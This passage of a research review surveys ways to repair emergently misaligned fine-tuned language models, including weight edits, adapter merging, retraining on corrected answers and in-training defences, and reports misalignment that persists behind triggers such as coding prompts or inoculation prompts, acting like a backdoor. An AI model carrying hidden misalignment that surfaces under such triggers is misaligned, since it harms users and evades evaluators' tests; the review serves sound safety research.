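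1. Add the leading persona direction to the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30. The strengths are 7.5%, 15%, 22.5% and 30% of the typical activation size at each layer.
2. At each strength, measure how far the misalignment margin rises above the same model's margin with nothing added.
3. Record the lowest strength that raises the margin by more than four nats, called the onset, and the slope of the rise.

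If the edit had removed the potential for misalignment, the edited model should have had a later onset and a shallower slope.

| Model | Direction added | Onset | Slope (nats per unit of strength) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Persona | 15% | 62.9 |
| Edited | Persona | 15% | 76.4 |
| Edited | Persona, extracted again after the edit | 15% | 76.1 |
| Edited | Random | Not reached | 1.1 |

The edit caused no detectable change in the onset, though the strengths were too widely spaced to reveal a small one. The slope became about 21% steeper (95% confidence interval 12% to 37%), which is evidence that the edit had not made misalignment any harder to induce.

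Nadaf then checked whether the behaviour had moved to a different direction. Repeating the original extraction on the edited model gave almost the same persona directions as before, with about 97% of them inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. Further training could not have restored them, because Nadaf did not train the model after editing it. They probably remained because the edit changed only six of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream, and the others could still write along the persona directions.

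An edit could stop a model from ever producing the direction and still fail the injection test. The edit limits what six matrices can write, but the test adds the direction straight to the residual stream, where later layers can read it. The repeated extraction is better evidence that the edit did not remove the direction, because there the model produced the direction itself after reading a description of a reckless writer.

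Nadaf also tried a trigger prompt, similar to those used for inoculation, without adding any direction. The edited model's misalignment margin rose, by more than the four-nat threshold according to the paper's main text but by less according to an appendix. Nadaf did not run the same test on the unedited model, so the prompt might raise the margin there too. The Python-string experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is stronger evidence that a trigger can bring back hidden misalignment, although it did not involve a weight edit.

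Glass and colleagues found that later training can also bring back a suppressed behaviour while the edit stays in place. Edits that stopped models from refusing requests lost more of their effect than edits that made answers shorter. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, which contained examples of refusals but little that discouraged short answers. How long an edit lasts may therefore depend on whether later training encourages the behaviour it suppressed.

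### Why an activation direction can miss the update

Nadaf's three edits assume that the weights responsible for misalignment write directly along the activation direction. But fine-tuning can change an early layer so that it writes something else, which later layers turn into the activation direction.

Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that a late layer adds three times the first coordinate to the second. Fine-tuning changes only an early layer, which now adds (2, 0) to the activation. The final activation changes by (2, 6), so researchers who compare final activations find the direction (1, 3) rather than the direction (1, 0) in which the early layer writes.

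A gradient can account for the late layer because it measures how much each output of the early layer affects the final activation along (1, 3). Increasing the first output by one unit changes the final activation by (1, 3), which adds 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. Increasing the second output by one unit changes it by (0, 1), which adds 3. The gradient is therefore (10, 3), which is close to the direction that fine-tuning changed.

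| Edit to the early layer's update | Early layer adds | Final activation changes by |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (2, 6) |
| Project out the activation direction (1, 3) | (1.8, −0.6) | (1.8, 4.8) |
| Project out the gradient direction (10, 3) | (0.17, −0.55) | (0.17, −0.06) |

Projecting the activation direction out of the weights leaves most of the change in place, while projecting out the gradient direction almost eliminates it. Projecting the activation direction, (1, 3), out of the final activation would also eliminate the change, so the same direction can work well on activations and badly on weights.

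In the original study of the misalignment direction, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model. According to Nadaf, the activation direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the output direction of a rank-one adapter that caused misalignment. Removing the activation direction from the activations at every layer lowered misalignment from 17% to 0.25%, but removing it from the adapter's update lowered misalignment only to 13%. The activation changes caused by the adapter became more similar to the activation direction in later layers, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.42 by layer 40.

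For a full model, a gradient-based mapping starts with the activation's coordinate along the direction d:

r(θ) = dᵀh(x; θ)

∇r(θ) = Jᵀd

The vector h is the activation for prompt x, and the matrix J describes how each entry of h depends on each weight. The gradient ∇r(θ) covers the weights in every earlier layer and accounts for the inputs they receive. Nadaf did not calculate this gradient, which takes one backward pass through the network per prompt.

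There is some theoretical support for using gradients. Liu and colleagues show that early in fine-tuning, a task vector points roughly along the average gradient of the model's output on the training task. The match may not last through a full training run, however. Nadaf calculated the gradient of the misalignment margin in the original model and compared it with several weight changes:

| Weight change | Cosine similarity with the gradient |
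|---|---|
| First training step on insecure code | 0.019 |
| First training step on harmless conversation | 0.024 |
| Complete updates of the three misaligned models | 0.003–0.004 |
| Random change | 0.000003 |

The complete updates were about a thousand times as close to the gradient as a random change was, but much further from it than a single step of harmless training was. The original model's gradient might therefore be a poor guide to editing a misaligned model. Researchers could instead calculate the gradient in the misaligned model and recalculate it as they change the weights.

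The three edits all translate activations into weights in the same way, so their failures are not independent evidence against weight editing. The write core contains far more of the fine-tuning update than the persona directions do, but no published study appears to have edited it after training. Nadaf is also the sole author of these results, which all come from one model fine-tuned only with LoRA. They may not carry over to full fine-tuning, which Drake and Eberstadt found can move activations the opposite way along the misalignment direction.

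### Edits that use gradients

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used gradients to choose individual weights instead of directions. Each weight w gets a score based on the loss L for a harmful answer:

score = w × ∂L/∂w

The score estimates how the loss on the harmful answer would change if the weight were set to zero. A negative score means the loss would rise, making the harmful answer less likely. The method sets the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that are also important for ordinary tasks.

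For emergent misalignment, Orgad and colleagues calculated the scores from the answers of a model already fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They then zeroed the chosen weights in a model without this training and fine-tuned it on harmful advice. It became less misaligned than a model with all its weights intact, but it still learned the harmful advice. In most cases, weights chosen with one kind of advice also reduced misalignment from another kind. Zeroing random weights did not have this effect.

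The edit was more selective than Nadaf's activation projection, which also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice itself. But it was made before the harmful fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show whether it could repair a model that is already misaligned. The edit may also be easy to reverse. In a separate experiment, Orgad and colleagues zeroed weights that help models comply with openly harmful requests, but fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored that ability.

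That experiment still shows that changing very few weights can reduce harmful behaviour. Zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers even when users tried to bypass the model's refusals. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests for financial advice. Ponkshe and colleagues had found that the main directions of weight updates did not separate safety from useful skills. The two results are compatible because a small set of important weights need not line up with any of those directions.

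*Thomson* (2026) also estimates how sensitive a model's predictions are to an edit, but uses the estimates to limit side effects. It applies a rank-one edit to suppress a misaligned behaviour that appears on a set of sensitive prompts. The edit's output direction is

b = −λv + b⊥

where v is an activation direction for the behaviour and b⊥ is at right angles to it. The first term pushes against the behaviour, and the method chooses the second to minimise the predicted effect on everything else. This could improve locality, but the edit still relies on an activation direction to identify the behaviour.

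Another option is to use the activation direction only to find the components that produce it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) calculates a direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, then traces it back to those components. The direction may also reflect the content or style of the answers, so the paper does not treat it as a pure measure of misalignment.

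### Subtracting part of the whole update

The closest test of subtracting only part of a misaligned model's task vector comes from Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They scaled down the adapters of misaligned models and filled the gap with another adapter:

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW_misaligned + λΔW_other

The other adapter was either random or trained on a harmless task, and was scaled to the same size as the misaligned one. The next table shows the misalignment rate after replacing a quarter of the update with a random adapter, as a percentage of the rate before the change.

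| Model and harmful training data | Broad misalignment kept | Harmful answers on the training subject kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (14B), medical advice | 38% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B), financial advice | 87% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), medical advice | 36% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), financial advice | 60% | 68% |

Broad misalignment usually faded faster than the harmful advice that had caused it. With a harmless adapter and λ = 0.4, the Qwen medical model kept 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its harmful medical answers. Zhou and Rodolà tested four models at seven values of λ. In 22 of the 28 cases, a significantly larger share of the harmful advice remained than of the broad misalignment. No case showed a significant difference in the other direction.

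This is a larger reduction in broad misalignment than any of Nadaf's edits to finished weights achieved, and it did not require finding a direction. The method might help a developer whose fine-tuning data teaches a useful skill but also causes misalignment. But the narrow behaviour in these models was itself harmful, so the results do not show that the method would preserve a useful skill equally well. The results also suggest that testing only for broad misalignment is risky, because a model could pass such a test and still give dangerous medical advice.

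## Merging or retraining misaligned models

Replacing part of a misaligned adapter with random numbers is a crude form of model merging, which developers normally use to combine the skills of separately fine-tuned models. Developers can also train the misaligned model further on good answers. Neither method requires finding the misalignment in the weights, so developers can still try both when an edit cannot remove it.

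### Merging with a benign or misaligned partner

Zhou and Rodolà also used their mixing formula to merge an adapter trained on bad medical advice with two partner adapters, one at a time. λ is the partner's share of the mix. One partner was trained on risky financial advice, which also causes broad misalignment, and the other was benign. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained after each merge.

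| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (14B), misaligned partner | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B), benign partner | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), benign partner | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% |

With a misaligned partner, 100% would mean that the merged model was as misaligned as the weighted average of its parents. With a benign partner, it would mean that merging had no effect.

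Merging two misaligned models may preserve the misalignment because they share the weight changes that cause it. Suppose the medical adapter changes three weights by (4, 3, 0), the financial adapter changes them by (4, 0, 3), and the change to the first weight causes broad misalignment. Averaging the two adapters gives (4, 1.5, 1.5), which keeps the full change to the first weight. Averaging the medical adapter with a benign one that leaves the first weight alone would reduce that change from 4 to 2.

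If misalignment fell in proportion to the weight change, half of the misalignment would remain in that case, but the measured figure was 1%. Misalignment therefore falls much more steeply than the weight change. A model may need a minimum shift in the harmful direction before it writes any harmful answers.

A minimum push could also explain why narrow harm outlasts broad misalignment. Suppose a harmful answer needs a push of at least 2, and fine-tuning supplies 6 on medical questions and 3 on other subjects. Merging with an unrelated partner at λ = 0.4 scales the update by 0.6, leaving pushes of 3.6 and 1.8, so only the medical answers stay harmful.

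Zhou and Rodolà suggest instead that an adapter stores its narrow behaviour more redundantly than the broad misalignment. They set random subsets of each adapter's entries to zero, and in all 30 comparisons more of the narrow behaviour survived than of the broad misalignment. With 60% of the entries left, Qwen kept about 30% of the narrow behaviour and no more than about 10% of the broad misalignment. But deleting 40% of the entries at random also weakens the adapter by about 40%. The result is close to the 37% of narrow behaviour and 10% of broad misalignment that remained after merging at λ = 0.4, so the experiment fits either explanation.

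It is uncertain how much narrow harm remains, because Zhou and Rodolà measured it with medical versions of the standard questions, such as what to do when bored in a hospital, rather than with ordinary requests for medical advice.

### Merging rules and the size of the partner

In these experiments, the partner had the same overall size as the misaligned adapter. Zhou and Rodolà also tried scaling down the misaligned adapter without a partner, which is the same as subtracting a fraction λ of its task vector. Broad misalignment again faded before the narrow harm, so an unrelated partner may add little to what partial subtraction achieves.

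Merging with an adapter that improves the model's behaviour can do more. When Zhou and Rodolà merged misaligned Llama adapters with one trained for a retrieval task, without adjusting its size, a 10% share of the retrieval adapter eliminated both the broad misalignment and the narrow harm. This was the strongest repair by merging in the study. The effect was more gradual when they scaled the retrieval adapter to match the misaligned one, so its original size probably contributed to the result. However, the misalignment rate counts only coherent answers, and they did not measure how the merge affected the model's useful skills.

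The merging rule also affected how much of the trained behaviour remained. At λ = 0.1, a plain weighted average kept 85% of both Qwen's broad misalignment and its narrow behaviour. TIES, which drops small entries and resolves sign conflicts between adapters, kept only 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow behaviour, even though developers use it to protect skills from interference.

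Dropping small entries does not by itself repair a model. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest 25% of Qwen's adapter entries, 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow behaviour survived. Keeping a random 25% preserved neither. They conclude that changing an update's direction matters more than dropping some of its entries. But the largest 25% also makes up much more of the update's total size than a random 25%, so the difference could come from how much of the update survives. In support of this, DARE, a rule that drops random entries and enlarges the rest to compensate, preserved about as much misalignment as plain averaging.

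All these merges combined LoRA adapters on a frozen model. Merging fully fine-tuned models might give different results, because full fine-tuning also changes weights that adapters do not change.

### Adding adapters or training on all the data

Merging several misaligned adapters could in principle cancel their effects. Nadaf tested this with bad data on code, medicine, finance and extreme sports. Nadaf trained one adapter on all four subjects together, using about 230,000 tokens of answers, and four others on one subject each, using a quarter of that amount per adapter. Nadaf then added the four single-subject adapters' weight changes together without further training. For comparison, Nadaf trained another adapter on an equally large mixture of harmless data.

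The next table breaks the misalignment margin into its two halves. The figures are rises in log-probability, in nats, compared with the original model.

| Adapter | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all four bad datasets | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Four separate adapters added together | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Trained on harmless data | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

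Adding the adapters together raised the probability of misaligned answers less than joint training did, and less than three of the four adapters did alone, so the updates interfered with one another. Before the experiment, Nadaf had chosen this probability, which is one half of the margin, as the main measure. Nadaf concludes that training on several subjects together adds something that merging does not.

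The full margin gives the opposite order, with the merged adapters favouring misaligned answers more strongly, because joint training also made the aligned answers much more likely. Neither measure separates good models from bad ones well. Training on harmless data raised the probability of misaligned answers almost as much as merging did, yet a judge rated only 1.0% of that model's written answers as misaligned, compared with 26.9% after joint training on bad data. Scoring the merged model's written answers would be a better test. Still, the margins give no sign that the four adapters cancelled one another's misalignment.

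Zhou and Rodolà found a clearer gap between merging and joint training in activation oracles, which are adapters trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle trained on two tasks together identified a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal with 23.7% accuracy. No merge of two single-task oracles exceeded 12.6%. In the Qwen oracle, 63% of the joint update, measured by squared size, lay outside what any weighted sum of the two separate updates could produce. The result of merging is therefore a poor guide to the result of training on the combined data.

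### Retraining on correct answers

Rapid recovery during retraining can be misleading. Rao and colleagues found that a fix that seemed to need only 40 examples depended on answer length. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) compared different kinds of retraining data while holding constant the number of examples, training steps and the approximate amount of answer text.

The starting models were versions of Qwen2.5 (14B) fine-tuned on equal numbers of bad medical answers and ordinary chats. Epifano trained each one for another 107 steps on 1,712 new examples. The table shows averages over three training runs. Misalignment is the share of misaligned answers among the coherent answers to 56 general questions. A second model scored the quality of medical answers from 0 to 100.

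| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | About 22 |
| General chat | 14.9% | About 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | About 73 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% | About 75 |

Training on general chat halved the misalignment, but training on correct medical answers removed most of what was left. Corrected answers outperformed general chat by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2). Correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections of the original answers, so a developer would need to know the subject of the bad data but not the individual examples.

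The correct answers also reduced the narrow harm, raising the scores for medical answers, but not to the original Qwen model's 85.5. Epifano also gave the models multiple-choice medical exams. All the models fine-tuned on different versions of the medical data scored within one point of the original, although their scores for written answers varied by more than 50 points, so the exams alone would not have detected the damage or the benefit of correcting the data.

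Epifano changed the data before the harmful fine-tuning and found a similar advantage for correct answers. Deleting half of the bad medical examples left misalignment at 26.3%, while replacing the same examples with correct answers lowered it to 14.1%. The number of training steps stayed fixed, so after deletion the model trained on the remaining bad examples slightly more often. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them had no clear benefit.

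These results fit Askin and colleagues' earlier finding that retraining on aligned answers worked much better than subtracting one activation direction. Retraining may work better partly because the aligned answers show the model what to write instead. Epifano did not test whether the misalignment returns after more training or under a trigger, so it is unclear how much of the misalignment the corrections removed.

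### Defences during fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can act before a model becomes misaligned. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five such defences:

- A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to those of the original model. Soligo and colleagues had applied such a penalty only to other subjects.
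- LDIFS, a similar penalty, limits changes in the model's activations.
- Preventative steering adds an "evil" activation direction during training.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, which gives it another explanation for the bad answers.
- Interleaving mixes harmless questions and answers into the training data, in an amount equal to 5% of it.

They also developed a version of interleaving that selects the most useful harmless examples. It gives each example the score

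(L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where L is the loss on the example's answer and ε is a small constant that prevents extreme scores. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under misaligned ones scores about 0.5. High scores identify answers that a misaligned model finds unusually hard to predict. Many of these were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out.

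They tested the defences on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, using insecure code and harmful legal, medical and security advice. The next table shows averages over the four datasets.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Misaligned answers on the training subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
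| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the middle column as a success, because it means the model still learned its narrow task from the customer's data. By that standard, interleaving selected examples was the best method. The KL penalty and preventative steering reduced broad misalignment about as much but also weakened the narrow behaviour. A developer who wants to remove harmful advice altogether would prefer a low figure in that column.

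Tests on harmless tasks are easier to interpret. One task gave arithmetic symbols new meanings, so the model had to depart from what it had already learned. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with altered symbols, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached only 0% or 1%. Most other defences had little effect. The KL penalty did no harm on a realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

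Preventative steering interfered with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own answers. Reinforcement learning alone raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with preventative steering at the strength used in the main experiments, accuracy fell to 38.3%. Interleaving and inoculation prompting did not interfere with learning. The mathematics results are averages of three runs, but each figure used for the misalignment table comes from a single run.

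Training less may also help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learned their target task before they developed broad misalignment, so a developer could stop training after the first and before the second. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions were unavailable, lowering the learning rate eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of its task performance.

### Misalignment that remains behind a trigger

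Interleaving relies on harmless data, which can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when harmless conversation made up only 10% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure was 25.0% with the coding system prompt, which asks for Python strings.

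The defence by Kaczér and colleagues might have the same weakness. They asked each standard question in three formats but report an average across all three, which could hide a high rate in one format. A test with prompts resembling each training set would show whether the selected examples prevent misalignment or confine it to such prompts.

A topic can also become a trigger without anyone designing it, producing an effect resembling a planted backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

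Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data shifts a model's behaviour everywhere and also teaches it to behave badly in contexts like those in the data. In the original insecure-code experiment, misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Harmless data counteracts the general shift but contains few examples that contradict the behaviour tied to a coding context.

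Retraining the model afterwards left much less misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After training on all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding system prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, spread over two of the eight questions, compared with none for the original GPT-4o.

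The exact rate is uncertain because, with 100 answers to each question and three training runs, 0.41% is only about 10 of 2,400 answers. But the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different source of harmless data. A low rate can still matter in a model with many users, particularly if they use it mainly for coding.

Inoculation prompting can also leave triggers for misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described it as malicious. The resulting models also misbehaved under harmless prompts, including one that described the model as "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompts did not cause misbehaviour in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

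In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Models trained without inoculation gave Hitler's name in 31% of answers when asked for their own in that format. Training with an inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters almost eliminated this in most models when they were tested without a system prompt. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The persona returned in many answers even when the models were instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

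How a model learns the bad behaviour affects how much misalignment remains after inoculation. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions from its own inoculated responses, it later gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when the training responses came from another model. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Inoculation may therefore work better in reinforcement learning, where models usually learn from their own reasoning and answers, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test that directly.

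### What each method needs

The methods differ in the materials they require and in how much a developer has to know about the fault:

| Method | Materials | Knowledge of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting part of the update | Weights from before and after fine-tuning | None for a fixed fraction; examples or a direction for a selective edit |
| Merging with a benign adapter | A compatible adapter trained from the same base model | Whether the partner shares the misalignment |
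| Retraining afterwards | The misaligned model and suitable examples | The subject of the bad data, for the best results |
| Defending during training | Control over the training run | Little, although selecting examples requires other misaligned models |

Subtraction and merging with an existing adapter need no training data. Of the three repairs, only retraining works without the weights from before fine-tuning, because it starts from the misaligned model. A developer who has those weights can instead discard the fine-tuned model and fine-tune again on better data, so repair is worthwhile only if it preserves something useful that the model learned from fine-tuning. Neither Zhou and Rodolà nor Epifano tested a model that had learned a valuable skill and broad misalignment from the same data.

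### Testing a repair fairly

A fair comparison would apply all three repairs to copies of one misaligned model, each with its own control. The control could be a random adapter of the same size for merging, and a random change of the same size for subtraction. For retraining, it should be general conversation with the same number of examples and similar answer lengths. Without this retraining control, Epifano might have credited the corrections with the whole fall from 28.5% to 2.4%, when general chat alone accounted for about half of it.

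The tests should score written answers to general questions, questions on the subject of the harmful data, and questions that test any skill worth keeping. The merging results show why the harmful subject needs its own score, and the medical exam results show why multiple-choice tests are not enough. Researchers should also report how many answers were incoherent.

Some prompts should resemble the training data in both format and subject. This is difficult when nobody knows what the bad data contained, and a wide range of ordinary prompts is only a partial substitute. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training eliminated misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

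A test with too few answers can also miss rare misalignment. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned when a trigger is present, a test of 100 answers has about a two-in-three chance of finding none. With 1,000 answers, that chance is below 2%.

To tell whether a repair removed the misalignment or only suppressed it, researchers could measure how strong a push to the activations brings it back, as Nadaf did after editing weights. They could also fine-tune the repaired model on ordinary data and test it again, then train it on a few of the original harmful examples. In this last step, they should compare it with a model that received the same corrective training but had never been misaligned. If the repaired model becomes misaligned in fewer steps, the repair has left part of the original change in place.
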